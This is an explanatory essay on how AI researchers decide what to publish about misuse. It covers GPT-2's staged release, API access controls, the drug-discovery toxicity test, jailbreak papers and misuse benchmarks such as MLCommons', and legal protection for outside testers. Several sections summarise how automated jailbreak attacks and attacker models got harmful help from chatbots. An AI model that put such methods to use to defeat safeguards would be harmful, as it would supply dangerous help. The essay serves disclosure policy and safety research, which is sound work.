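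By November, readers in Cornell's study had given the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI now leaned towards releasing the full model because it was only slightly more convincing than the one already public. A weakness of this reasoning is that a developer who compares each stage only with the previous one can end up releasing a dangerous model after a series of small steps.

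Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could recognise text from versions of GPT-2 trained further on a particular subject.

OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text. In August OpenAI had estimated that a usable system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. At 95% accuracy, false alarms can outnumber correct detections. If 100 of 10,000 articles came from GPT-2 and the detector were right 95% of the time about both generated and genuine articles, it would catch 95 of the generated articles but also flag 495 of the 9,900 genuine ones.

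OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model on November 5, as Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) reported. OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found people discussing spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases.

This is weak evidence of whether the delay was useful. OpenAI could not watch what people did with copies on their own computers, and it conceded that it couldn't know of every threat. The full model was also not yet public while OpenAI was looking. OpenAI would have seen much the same thing whether GPT-2 was never dangerous or the delay had worked. The staged release did produce the first measurements of credibility and detection, and it showed that outside researchers could study a withheld model under an agreement.

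### Copies and critics

OpenAI had said from the start that other researchers could reproduce its work. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had done so, some of which were willing to delay releasing their versions. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, held back large versions too. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he had copied the full model and would publish it, then changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. His copy turned out to be much weaker than the original.

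Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, published their own version of the full GPT-2 model on August 22, 2019, two days after OpenAI's third release stage. They put the cost of the computing at about $50,000. They wanted to show that a malicious group could do the same and that withholding the original was futile. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) reports an interview in which Gokaslan contrasted OpenAI's delay of several months with the month or so he said was common for software flaws.

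In September, the software company Salesforce released a model slightly larger than the one OpenAI had withheld. OpenAI's delay had therefore kept a model of that size from the public for a little over six months. In November, OpenAI acknowledged that larger models were already available, and said it had kept to its release schedule to give other developers a complete example to learn from.

Critics disagreed about what was wrong with the decision. Anima Anandkumar, a machine learning researcher at Caltech and Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing reproducible science. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he approved of a gradual release but doubted that it needed so much fanfare. Richard Socher, Salesforce's chief scientist, first argued that such models weren't dangerous. When Salesforce released its own model, he accepted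 that they were dangerous and argued that the danger was a reason to publish them, so that researchers could study it.

Rowan Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute had the best evidence for that position. They built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and reported in *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019) that it detected its own articles with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best alternative. They first gave the largest version to researchers who asked for it by email, and released it publicly some months later.

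Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, answered that AI researchers would eventually have to handle much more dangerous work and had no past cases to learn from, so OpenAI was creating one. This is a reasonable defence of the experiment even if GPT-2 was harmless. But people who conclude that the first warning was exaggerated may pay less attention to the next.

OpenAI also decided for itself who got early access to the full model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board make this choice, partly so that testers don't have to worry about losing access if they publish something unflattering. Even a well-chosen group can leak a model. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI tried to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages in 2022, starting with a version on the company's servers, but the weights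 leaked 12 days later. Anyone who has the weights, which are the model's learned parameters, can run the model.

### Does publication help attackers or defenders more?

Both sides in the GPT-2 argument drew on computer security. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, asked whether that field's lessons applied to AI research. They tried to work out when a publication, which can help both attackers and defenders, helps one more than the other.

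An attacker gains little from a paper if he would have got the knowledge anyway, through his own work or from other attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession. He also gains little if he can't understand the paper or lacks the money and skill to use it. The people who gain most can apply a result but could not have discovered it. Which people these are depends on what the researchers release. An original insight mostly helps experts, code helps weaker programmers, and weights help people who could not afford to train the model.

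Researchers often justify publishing by saying that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would not count this in favour of publishing, and suggest that researchers ask instead which decision they would want the whole field to adopt. That is a sensible way to set a norm, but one laboratory cannot make the others follow it. In August 2019, two researchers outside OpenAI released a replication of the largest GPT-2 model while OpenAI was still withholding the original.

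Defenders, too, may already have the knowledge or be unable to use it. How much they gain also depends on how many people will start working on a defence, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

These tests favor disclosing software flaws, because patches are often quick to write, complete and easy to distribute. Flaws are also plentiful and fairly easy to find, so attackers may know of one before it is published. The argument slightly overstates the case for disclosure, since users were slow to install patches in the studies by Nappa and others, but they did have a patch to install.

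Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that publishing AI research helps defenders as much as disclosing software vulnerabilities does, because misuse of AI often exploits social habits. People trust a familiar voice or assume that a person wrote the letter they are reading, and a software update can't change these habits. Detection is only a partial answer, since the Grover team found that after a detector had removed the articles it recognised, the remaining ones were harder to catch. Large platforms such as Facebook also employ many AI researchers, so they are likely to discover a technique without help and gain less from its publication.

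One of their examples illustrates the argument. In 2019 criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice and tricked a British energy company into sending them about €220,000. Suppose a laboratory then had to decide whether to publish a model that copies voices. Most fraudsters couldn't build one, but many could run one, so publication would help them a lot. A finance department can protect itself by calling the executive back on a known number before it pays. It needs a warning to adopt that rule, but it doesn't need the model. The model might help improve software that screens calls for artificial voices, but such software would require monitoring private conversations and would sometimes flag real people. The laboratory could also share the model privately with the few teams building that software.

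On these assumptions, the laboratory should publish the warning and withhold the model. The case only partly supports the claim that social weaknesses are hard to fix, because calling back takes a company almost no effort. Families are harder to protect from the same trick, because each would have to learn about it and remember it during a frightening call.

Shevlane and Dafoe called their analysis preliminary. They concluded that publishing risky AI research would worsen security in a significant fraction of cases, but they did not measure any of the factors. They said that anyone deciding whether to publish should also weigh benefits unrelated to security, such as scientific progress and outside scrutiny of laboratories, which their analysis left out.

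A defence is easier to deploy widely if one organisation can apply it for everyone. A company can do this if it keeps the model on its own servers, as OpenAI did with its next model.

### GPT-3 behind an API

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI kept the weights private and in June began offering access through an application programming interface (API), which let a developer's software send text to GPT-3 on OpenAI's servers and receive a reply. The announcement, *OpenAI API* (2020), gave commercial reasons for this and said that few outsiders could run such a large model. It also said OpenAI could change or end access if harmful uses appeared, which it could not do with a model people had downloaded.

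OpenAI controlled access at several points.

1. Developers joined a waiting list and described what they wanted to do. OpenAI admitted them gradually.
2. Those it admitted could experiment, but needed approval before they offered an application to the public. Reviewers considered how open-ended it was, who would use it and how the developer planned to prevent misuse.
3. Rate limits restricted how much text a developer could request in a given time, which made it harder to produce spam in bulk.
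4. OpenAI monitored use after launch and could require changes or close an account.

Monitoring could reveal misuse that a review had missed. In April 2021 OpenAI found that some players of AI Dungeon, an adventure game built on GPT-3, were making it write sexual scenes involving children, and told Latitude, the game's maker, to act. Latitude added a filter. The control worked, but players who had done nothing wrong lost some privacy. *Wired* reported the following month that the filter also blocked innocent stories and that players were angry to learn that staff might read their private ones.

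OpenAI also learned how people tried to misuse GPT-3, something it had been unable to learn with GPT-2. In *Lessons Learned on Language Model Safety and Misuse* (2022), it reported stopping hundreds of people who had tried to do so. It had prepared mainly for dangers such as political disinformation, but the abuse it found included spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play.

OpenAI later dropped its checks before access. It ended the waiting list for developers in supported countries in November 2021. A year later, it stopped requiring them to register applications and relied on automated and manual monitoring instead.

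OpenAI attributed the end of the waiting list to better safeguards, including a free content filter and models that followed instructions more reliably. Scale probably mattered too, since by March 2021 more than 300 applications were using GPT-3, which was producing 4.5 billion words a day. Developers could also use other models. Leahy, who had held back his copy of GPT-2, had helped found EleutherAI, a volunteer group that published a series of language models from 2021, and other companies were selling access to theirs. A strict review protects the public less when rejected applicants can go elsewhere. It also turns away customers, and outsiders can't tell how much that influenced OpenAI's decision.

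Shevlane called this kind of arrangement structured access in a 2022 paper of that name. It mainly disadvantaged independent researchers, who could send GPT-3 questions but could not examine its parameters. To repeat a test, they depended on OpenAI to keep the same version available. Checks on identity and purpose returned in 2026 for some of the most capable models.

### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

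An API gives a company control over a model but doesn't help a researcher decide what to put in a paper. OpenAI had begun working on that question in 2019 with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups. In May 2021, the Partnership published *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, which makes two recommendations for each of three groups.

- Individual researchers should include more information in their papers to help readers judge the possible effects of the work, and should make discussion of harmful effects a normal part of research.
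- Research leaders should have their teams consider those effects earlier in a project, and should give credit to staff who identify them.
- Conferences and journals should ask peer reviewers whether the authors have dealt seriously with possible harms, and should set up a separate review for papers that raise particular risks.

The advice to start early resembles the Fink committee's. But US biologists had a funder that could refuse to pay, while most large AI laboratories paid for their own research, so the Partnership could only persuade. Its recommendations concern how to consider harm and do not identify findings that a researcher should withhold. NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, had already begun in 2020 to require authors to discuss the broader impact of their work. Authors could do this in a few sentences written after finishing the research, which is the habit the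 Partnership hoped to change.

### The drug-discovery test

Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins worked at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina that uses AI to look for medicines. The organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats invited the company to speak about how others might misuse such software. Ekins told Radiolab's *40,000 Recipes for Murder* (2022) that the question had not occurred to them. To answer it, they ran an adversarial evaluation of their own system.

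The software normally proposes new molecules that might treat a disease and avoids toxic ones. For the test, the researchers had it look for toxic molecules instead. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that it produced 40,000 candidates in less than six hours on an ordinary computer. The candidates included known chemical weapons and new molecules that the software predicted would be more toxic than some of those weapons.

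Urbina and Ekins were alarmed and stopped without narrowing down the list or making any of the molecules. They considered deleting the file and saying nothing, but decided that other people could easily do the same and that their profession should know. They spoke at the conference and then, with two colleagues, published a short article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022. That month they also briefed officials from the White House science office and the National Security Council.

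They withheld the list of molecules, which Urbina encrypted on a computer with no internet connection. Ekins refused to give the data to the White House officials or to other scientists who asked for it. No rule required him to share the list or to protect it, so the decision was his as the head of a small company, much as the decision about GPT-2 had been OpenAI's.

Withholding the list may have added little safety. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review of drug-discovery methods, credits the researchers with withholding operational detail, but Ekins himself told Radiolab that it was bad enough to have published an article telling people how to do it. If he is right, anyone with the skill to make a new chemical weapon could probably also have produced a similar list, while most people who needed the list could not have made anything on it. By Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning,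 few attackers would have both needed the list and been able to use it. Withholding it was still sensible, since few defenders needed it and nobody could have withdrawn it once it was published.

Secrecy also prevented outsiders from checking the result, as it had with the botulinum toxin in 2013. The review concludes that the test showed how easily someone could redirect such software, but not that the new molecules were toxic, because nobody had tested them. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, found the article too alarmist. She told Radiolab that the researchers had something like a list of ingredients for a cake that only an exceptional chef could bake, and that weapons scientists had often failed even to modify known agents. Elana Fertig, a computational biologist at Johns Hopkins University, replied in effect that having so many candidates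 could still speed up the work. The test had no comparison group, so it could not show how much uplift the software gave.

The researchers proposed several controls on drug-discovery models:

- a waiting list, with checks on applicants' credentials before they could use sensitive models, code or data
- access through an API, with the code and data available only on request
- limits on who could use the API and on how many molecules they could generate at once
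- a hotline for reporting anyone who was developing toxic molecules for other than medical purposes.

King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) reports that the researchers, including Filippa Lentzos, who worked at the college, wanted better ethics training for science students and a discussion of wider effects in grant applications.

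Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought regulation would be premature until someone showed that the technology made weapons easier to develop. The proposals also could not stop people from using tools they already had. OpenAI could put GPT-3 behind an API because it had never released the weights, but Urbina and Ekins had built much of their system from open-source software and public databases. An API could therefore control access only to future models of this kind.

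## 2023 to 2026: what jailbreak papers and misuse benchmarks publish and withhold

Urbina and Ekins tested their own software, so they had no other company to warn before publishing. Most jailbreak researchers test chatbots that belong to someone else, so they have to decide whether to tell the developers first and whether to print the prompts that worked. In 2023 and 2024, the teams behind two well-known papers warned developers and then published their methods. In 2026, some small teams withheld their prompts but warned nobody.

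### Early papers: a warning, then full publication

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) described a way to generate jailbreaks automatically. A jailbreak developed on one model often worked on others, including closed commercial ones. Before publishing, the researchers shared their results with the companies that ran those closed models, though their ethics statement doesn't specify how far in advance. They expected the printed examples to stop working but did not know whether anyone could fix the underlying weakness.

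The team said they published in full because the technique was easy to implement, similar ones had already appeared, and any determined group would have found it eventually. People were also sharing handwritten jailbreaks widely, so the researchers thought theirs would add little harm "for the time being". They expected the risk to grow as AI systems began to act on their own.

Most of this argument concerns what attackers already had or could easily get, which Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. The argument is weakest for people who can run a published program but could not have invented it. Warning companies also achieved less than it would have for a software bug, because a company could block the prompts it received, but anyone with the method could generate more.

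Zou and colleagues also published a test set called AdvBench. They wrote 50 harmful requests and 100 harmful statements by hand, then used a model without safeguards to generate more in the same style. Later researchers used it to test models and to build new attacks.

In April 2024 Anthropic published *Many-shot jailbreaking*, which describes a technique that worked on its own models and on other companies' models. Before publishing, Anthropic put some defences in place and shared the details in confidence with researchers at rival companies and universities, though it did not say publicly how far in advance. Training the model to refuse such prompts only delayed the jailbreak, but screening and altering prompts before they reached the model cut the success rate from 61% to 2% in one test.

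Anthropic hoped that publication would bring more researchers to the problem and encourage developers to share such findings with each other. It thought the technique was so simple that others would soon discover it. It also argued that current models could not cause a catastrophe but future ones might, so it was better to work on jailbreaks early.

The confidential briefing resembles how CERT/CC handled a flaw that several products shared. Anthropic had an advantage over outside researchers because its staff could build and test a defence before the announcement. But Anthropic's last argument, like the "for the time being" in the 2023 paper, depends on how weak the models of the day were, so it supports full publication less as models improve.

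### Withheld prompts and no warning

For *ADVERSA* (2026), Harry Owiredu-Ashley, an independent researcher, trained a language model to attack other models. He reports 15 conversations between this attacker and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The attacker obtained harmful help in four of them. He ran each combination of model and harmful goal only once and warns readers not to treat the success rates as stable properties of the models.

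He withheld the attack prompts because the exact wording could help attackers without helping researchers much. He also withheld the descriptions of two of the five goals. Researchers who want to repeat the work can ask him for the full material. He did not notify any of the three companies before publication, reasoning that he had found no new technical flaw and that earlier papers had already described the general types of attack.

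Withholding the prompts from the four successful conversations gives limited protection, because Owiredu-Ashley lists the attacker model among the things he released. He built it because ordinary models make unreliable attackers. In his early tests, GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attack prompts. Anyone with a model that seldom refuses can generate new prompts to replace the withheld ones. The attacker model has practical limits, since he ran it on four data-centre processors and it tended to drift from its goal in long conversations. Even so, it is probably more useful to an unskilled attacker than the withheld prompts would be.

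Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), a team at Vulcan Research in Singapore, made similar choices about what to publish in *AMT-X*. They tested six models on seven kinds of harmful request. Depending on the run, their automated attacker succeeded in 97.6% to 100% of cases by a lenient standard, and in 66.7% to 78.6% when the answer had to contain complete and usable detail. They withheld the raw text of the attacks and the transcripts with complete harmful answers, and restricted access to their records on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But they published a working version of the attack program and a paraphrased list of its 31 techniques.

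Shen and colleagues did not notify the developers in advance. They regarded the work as measuring a known weakness because it combined techniques that were already public, and they offered to share details with affected companies on request. They had followed a stricter rule in earlier tests of live services, where they found specific, exploitable flaws. In those tests they stopped once they had proved that an attack was possible, took no user data, told the providers, and confirmed the repairs before publishing.

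The owner of a live service can repair a specific flaw in it, but nobody knows how to repair the general tendency of models to comply with persistent attackers. That explains the difference, but it doesn't fully justify sending no notice. Security researchers still report a familiar kind of bug in a new product, because the company may not know the product has it. Similarly, a developer may know that jailbreaks exist without knowing which kinds of harmful request its latest model answers in usable detail. Telling the developers of six models would have taken little effort.

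Withholding prompts without notifying anyone is also only half of coordinated disclosure. It makes the attacks harder to copy, but it gives developers no time to work on a defence if they never receive the details.

A third small project, *BioRefusalAudit* (DeLeeuw, 2026), restricted access to its riskiest material. It examined whether small open-weight models reliably refuse dangerous biology requests. Caleb DeLeeuw, another independent researcher, built most of it during a weekend hackathon in April 2026. The test set has 75 prompts: 23 on harmless biology, 30 on dual-use topics and 22 that come close to a real hazard. Anyone can download the first two groups, but users must fill in a form to get the third, signing an attestation (a formal statement accepting the conditions of use).

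DeLeeuw also chose a licence that prohibits use in weapons systems and lets an injured party sue over violations. He published his findings openly because he had found no new vulnerability and anyone could observe the same behaviour through ordinary testing. He recommends that later users who find a way to switch off a model's refusals tell the developer before publishing.

These measures cost almost nothing, which matters to someone working alone. An attestation deters people with a reputation or a job to lose, but someone planning a crime can lie. The arrangement seems proportionate for this test set because DeLeeuw wrote the prompts so that a lecturer could say them aloud in a university biology class. The same measures would be poor protection for an answer key to a dangerous laboratory procedure.

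### Four ways to release a misuse benchmark

A jailbreak paper can be useful even if readers never run the attack, but other people have to be able to run a benchmark. Its creators therefore need to choose terms of access.

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues made all of *HarmBench* (2024) public, and Patrick Chao and colleagues did the same with *JailbreakBench* (2024). Nathaniel Li and colleagues removed the most sensitive questions from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) before publishing it. Jasper Götting and colleagues share the full *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025) only under restriction. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that maintains shared benchmarks, published pooled scores but kept its attacks private (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, 2026).

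| Benchmark | Size | Terms of access |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 400 harmful requests in text form | Anyone can download the requests, attack methods and scoring model |
| JailbreakBench | 100 harmful requests | Anyone can download the requests and the jailbreak prompts that researchers submit |
| WMDP | 3,668 multiple-choice questions | Anyone can download the questions left after the sensitive ones were cut |
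| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 questions | Approved developers and researchers can use the full set under restriction |
| MLCommons v1.0 | 264 harmful requests and 12 jailbreaks | Anyone can read the scores; only authorised reviewers can see the attack prompts |

Open release makes it easier for people with few resources both to test models and to attack them. Owiredu-Ashley, who had no institutional funding, took his five goals from AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench. He also built his attacker model's training data from these three sets, which had 520, 400 and 100 requests, and added synthetic examples to reach more than 10,000.

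Open benchmarks also become less useful over time. Maple and colleagues point out that developers can train on public prompts and tune their models against a public scoring system, which raises scores without making the models harder to jailbreak. They cite BenchRisk, an earlier assessment of benchmarks, which found that most public ones have almost no lasting value. Some creators have sought a compromise between publishing everything and withholding it. SORRY-Bench requires users to apply for its data and is updated with new versions, while JBDistill generates new prompts to replace those that models may have seen.

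The questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) cover biology, chemistry and cyber security. They test knowledge that is closely related to dangerous knowledge or a precursor to it, so its creators can publish the questions without publishing instructions. This also makes WMDP easy to use. DeLeeuw, for example, used its accompanying biology texts to train analysis tools on a laptop-grade graphics card with 4 GB of memory.

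Stand-in questions measure danger only indirectly. A model that fails them probably lacks the background for serious harm, but passing doesn't show that a model would be useful in a laboratory. This is one reason researchers later ran uplift trials with people.

The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in virology experiments more directly, so its questions and answers would be more useful to someone who wanted to cause harm. Expert virologists with internet access averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44% on the test. Readers can use this published comparison without seeing the questions, but they have to trust that the questions are sound and the answer key is right.

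The more closely one of these tests resembles the hazard, the less widely its creators can share it. MLCommons had to be careful even with its scores, because its benchmark compares named models that anyone can download.

### How MLCommons tested the models

MLCommons published version 1.0 of its jailbreak benchmark in October 2026. It tested eight open-weight models, chosen mainly by number of downloads in the previous month. Maple and colleagues say they left out closed models because a company that runs a model on its own servers could keep the secret prompts sent to it and might prohibit adversarial testing in its terms of service.

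The 264 seed prompts are plain harmful requests, with 24 for each of 11 hazards such as violent crime, hate and self-harm. The team picked them from about 12,000 public practice prompts. It kept requests that at least two of 12 models had answered unsafely, and favoured those that most models had handled safely. Two reviewers made the final choice. The tested models received each request plain and again with a jailbreak applied. MLCommons took all its jailbreaks from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions. It implemented 12 but left one out of the results because the automated scoring could not handle it.

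The scoring system rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it treated the harm as acceptable, and separately from 0 to 2 on how much it would help someone carry it out. Fixed rules for each hazard then turned the ratings into a verdict of safe or unsafe. The main measure is the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = share of safe answers to plain requests − share of safe answers under attack

Maple and colleagues found that the average rate of unsafe answers across all eight models rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. But the gap averaged about 21 points for the three models with no more than 31 billion parameters, which implies an average of roughly zero for the five larger ones. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. They may have been robust, or they may have misinterpreted the altered requests or refused anything that looked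 like a jailbreak.

Both rates may also be too high, because the automated judges tended to mark safe answers as unsafe. The team chose seed prompts that had already drawn unsafe answers from some models, so 11.08% is not an estimate of how often these models give unsafe answers in ordinary use.

### What MLCommons published and what it kept

MLCommons decided what to release as follows.

1. It treated every release as irreversible.
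2. It judged all the material by its worst realistic harm instead of the harm it would typically expect. For each hazard, it considered how severe, widespread and reversible that harm would be, and whether the content had any lawful purpose. It also asked whether attackers mainly lacked information or physical materials, and how skilled they were likely to be.
3. It showed preliminary results and its disclosure plan to working-group members and outside experts. Child-safety specialists in Europe and North America reviewed the plan for child sexual exploitation.
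4. It gave the models' developers 14 days' notice. They could decline publication only if a licence or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, and none of the eight models had such a term.

The two-week notice period is much shorter than Project Zero's 90 days, but with open-weight models it could not have served the same purpose. It at least gives developers time to dispute a result or prepare a response.

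The outcome was a mixture of open, pooled and restricted material.

| Treatment | Material |
|---|---|
| Published for each model | Overall grade and Resilience Gap |
| Published only as a pooled figure for all eight models | Results for each hazard and for each category of attack |
| Published as a description of the method | Scoring rubric, rules for the verdict, stages of the scoring system and its measured error rates |
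| Kept for authorised reviewers | The specific attacks, altered prompts, code, models' answers, human ratings and the inner workings of the scoring system |

Judging material by its worst realistic harm leads to more caution than weighing expected harm, which discounts a catastrophe by how unlikely it is. The judgment then depends heavily on what counts as "realistic", since someone can imagine a terrible use for almost any result. Maple and colleagues list the factors they considered but give no formula for combining them, so another group could follow the same steps and reach a different decision.

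One of the two hazards that received the closest scrutiny was weapons capable of mass harm, which the benchmark calls indiscriminate weapons. Their effects could be catastrophic and hard to contain, and a lack of specialised knowledge helps stop people from making them. MLCommons expects never to publish more than pooled results for this hazard, because a score for each model would point a would-be attacker to the most helpful model, which its developer could not withdraw.

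The child-safety experts said that each model's results on child sexual exploitation would help organisations that respond to this abuse, and MLCommons expects to publish them in future. This is the only hazard whose content has no lawful purpose, but the scores contain none of the prompts or answers, so it is sensible to treat them differently.

One of the consortium's members suggested publishing sensitive figures like a model's result for a particular hazard only with a margin of error, and MLCommons agreed. Version 1.0 could not meet this condition because its scoring system made more mistakes than MLCommons considered acceptable and returned only a yes or no. Any margin of error would have accounted for chance in picking the prompts but not for the chance that the scoring was wrong.

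Even the first kind of uncertainty is large with 24 seed prompts. If a model gave unsafe answers to three of the 24 plain requests, its rate would be 12.5%, with a standard 95% interval of about 4% to 31%. A model with six unsafe answers would have twice that rate, but the difference could easily be chance. Maple and colleagues therefore withheld each model's results for all 11 hazards, not just the most sensitive ones.

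This makes it harder for people to choose a model. A school choosing a homework assistant can see each model's overall grade, but not which of the eight models gives the most unsafe answers about self-harm. MLCommons plans to publish such results once its measurements are good enough.

### Can anyone check a withheld result?

If a team withholds its prompts, readers have to take its word that the attacks worked and that it counted successes fairly. This objection is serious in this field because a success rate depends heavily on how success is defined. In Shen and colleagues' study, changing the definition moved the rate by up to 33 percentage points.

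When MLCommons tested published attacks, Maple and colleagues could not reproduce some of the reported success rates. Some researchers had counted any answer that was not an explicit refusal as a success, while others had required the model to fulfil the harmful request. Newer models may also have resisted older attacks. Because the methods were public, MLCommons could at least find the discrepancies and look for reasons.

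The MLCommons benchmark contained a mistake that readers could not have found from the published scores alone. MLCommons had meant to exclude any model it used to create attacks, since those attacks might work unusually well against that model. After running the tests, the team found that one attack had used a version of Qwen2.5-7B, which was also among the eight models tested. To their credit, Maple and colleagues disclosed this. They kept the result, warned that it might make the model look too vulnerable, and calculated that removing the attack would not change the model's grade.

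If every jailbreak researcher published only a success rate, others would also have less to build on. MLCommons does not invent jailbreaks, so its private benchmark depends on other people describing theirs. Without those descriptions, the next benchmark would have to rely on private exchanges between laboratories, which could easily exclude independent researchers.

Outside checks seem to be uncommon even when secrecy does not prevent them. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Keivan Navaie (2026) of Lancaster University examined ten papers on AI alignment, three of them about red-teaming or safety evaluation. He found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim, and only one met his standard for transparency and disclosure. The sample is tiny, so the true share of papers citing such checks could be as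 high as 28%. Navaie was the only rater, and his figures do not show how many teams notified a developer or restricted access to their material. He is working on a larger study with a second rater.

Supporters of restriction answer that people can check a result without everyone seeing the material. MLCommons keeps its prompts, answers and scoring records for authorised auditors and trusted researchers. These reviewers could in principle check more than a reader of an open paper can, because the records include the original answers and human ratings. But the only completed review that Maple and colleagues mention is a member organisation's examination of the attack code. That is better than no review, but a member has an interest in the project's success. The case for restriction would be stronger if an outsider rescored a random sample of answers and published the error rate.

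Held-out sets, which are test items kept private, offer another check. MLCommons has more than 24,000 prompts in each supported language for its general safety benchmark, divided between a public practice set and a private official set. If a model does much better on the public set, its developer may have trained on those prompts. The jailbreak benchmark is only partly protected because version 1.0 took its seed prompts from the public set. Maple and colleagues say later versions should use the private one. A held-out set can help detect cheating by developers, but it doesn't show whether testers scored the responses correctly.

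Navaie proposed a more general answer in July 2026. Researchers who withhold material would still publish the reasons for the restriction and evidence that it exists. His disclosure ladder has four levels.

- At level 0, researchers publish the code, the evaluation procedure and overall results, along with any data they can legally share.
- At level 1, they publish the work but remove dangerous prompts, model weights or attack details, and they record why.
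- At level 2, they give the sensitive material to vetted outsiders who can repeat or attack the work under agreed terms.
- At level 3, they announce the restriction and its reasons immediately, then release the material once the risk has fallen or a defence exists.

A committee would choose the level. Its members would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and at least one outside expert in the subject. The committee would record who could misuse the material and in what way, how likely and serious the harm would be, and whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it. It would also record the chosen level and a date or condition for reconsidering it. The members would sign a public log entry. Anyone could challenge the decision, and a committee with at least half new members would then review it.

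Owiredu-Ashley's handling of his prompts would fall between levels 1 and 2 of Navaie's scheme, since he removed them, explained why and offered them to researchers on request. But he made the decision alone, and anyone he turned down would have nobody to appeal to. A committee would probably have asked why he withheld the prompts but released the model that generated them. MLCommons comes closer to Navaie's scheme, with its outside advisers, written reasons and plan to reconsider at the next version.

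Navaie wants a committee for every restriction, though he scales his other requirements to the importance of the claim, so exploratory work needs little more than clear labels and a list of uncertainties. A committee is a heavy requirement for someone who builds a project in a weekend. A lone researcher might find it easier to publish everything, or to publish nothing and say nothing. Universities or conferences could reduce the burden by running standing committees that independent researchers can use.

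The delayed release at level 3 works best when someone can say in advance what would make the material safe, as the Californian botulinum team did. A jailbreak prompt may become harmless once every affected developer has blocked it. But a chatbot's correct answer about making a weapon may never become safe to release, so it would stay at level 2 indefinitely, and checking it would always depend on who counts as vetted.

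## 2023 to 2026: legal protection and reporting channels for outside testers

Testers who report a jailbreak often have to admit breaking the developer's terms of service, which commonly prohibit trying to get harmful answers or bypass safeguards. This gives them a reason not to report it. From 2023, researchers pressed AI companies to promise not to punish good-faith testing, and two companies opened channels for reporting jailbreaks. By late 2026, testers could choose between paid programmes that required secrecy and an unpaid programme that didn't require it but covered only cyber security.

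### What an outside tester risks

The most likely penalty for an outside tester is losing an account. A developer watching for misuse sees a long series of dangerous requests and may not be able to tell a researcher from a criminal. The developer can close the account without a court's permission, and the ban can end a study halfway through.

Legal action is less likely but could have far worse consequences. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation and lets companies sue over it. Jailbreakers mostly enter text through accounts they are entitled to use, and the Supreme Court narrowed the law in 2021, so a conviction seems unlikely. But few independent researchers could afford to defend themselves in court.

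In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, who try to avoid harm, and who use what they learn mainly to make such systems safer. It does not bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing. Because the policy is limited to security flaws, it may not protect someone who tests a chatbot for dangerous advice or racial bias.

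Copyright law is a separate problem because the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical barriers that protect copyrighted works, including software. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years, and one already covered security research. Researchers asked for another to cover testing AI models for bias and other harmful output. In October 2024 the Librarian refused on the advice of the Copyright Office, which had concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from the platforms' control over access. An exemption from copyright law would not change that control.

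No company can give a tester permission to make images of child sexual abuse. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *FLARE-AI* that possessing or submitting such material, real or synthetic, may be illegal even as evidence of a flaw. If a tester asks an image generator for this material and the safeguards fail, she may have committed a crime, and attaching the result to her report could be another.

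In November 2025 the British government announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can produce child abuse images. The proposal also covered extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Independent researchers without this authorisation would still risk prosecution for running the same tests.

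### Promises not to sue or ban

A company can remove some of these risks with a safe harbor, a promise not to sue or ban a researcher who tests in good faith and within stated rules. OpenAI had one for security researchers by April 2023. The company treated research within its rules as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, promised not to bring copyright claims, and waived any of its terms that interfered with the research. But the policy covered only infrastructure such as websites and cloud storage, so someone who found a way into OpenAI's servers had clearer protection than someone who got ChatGPT to explain how to make a poison.

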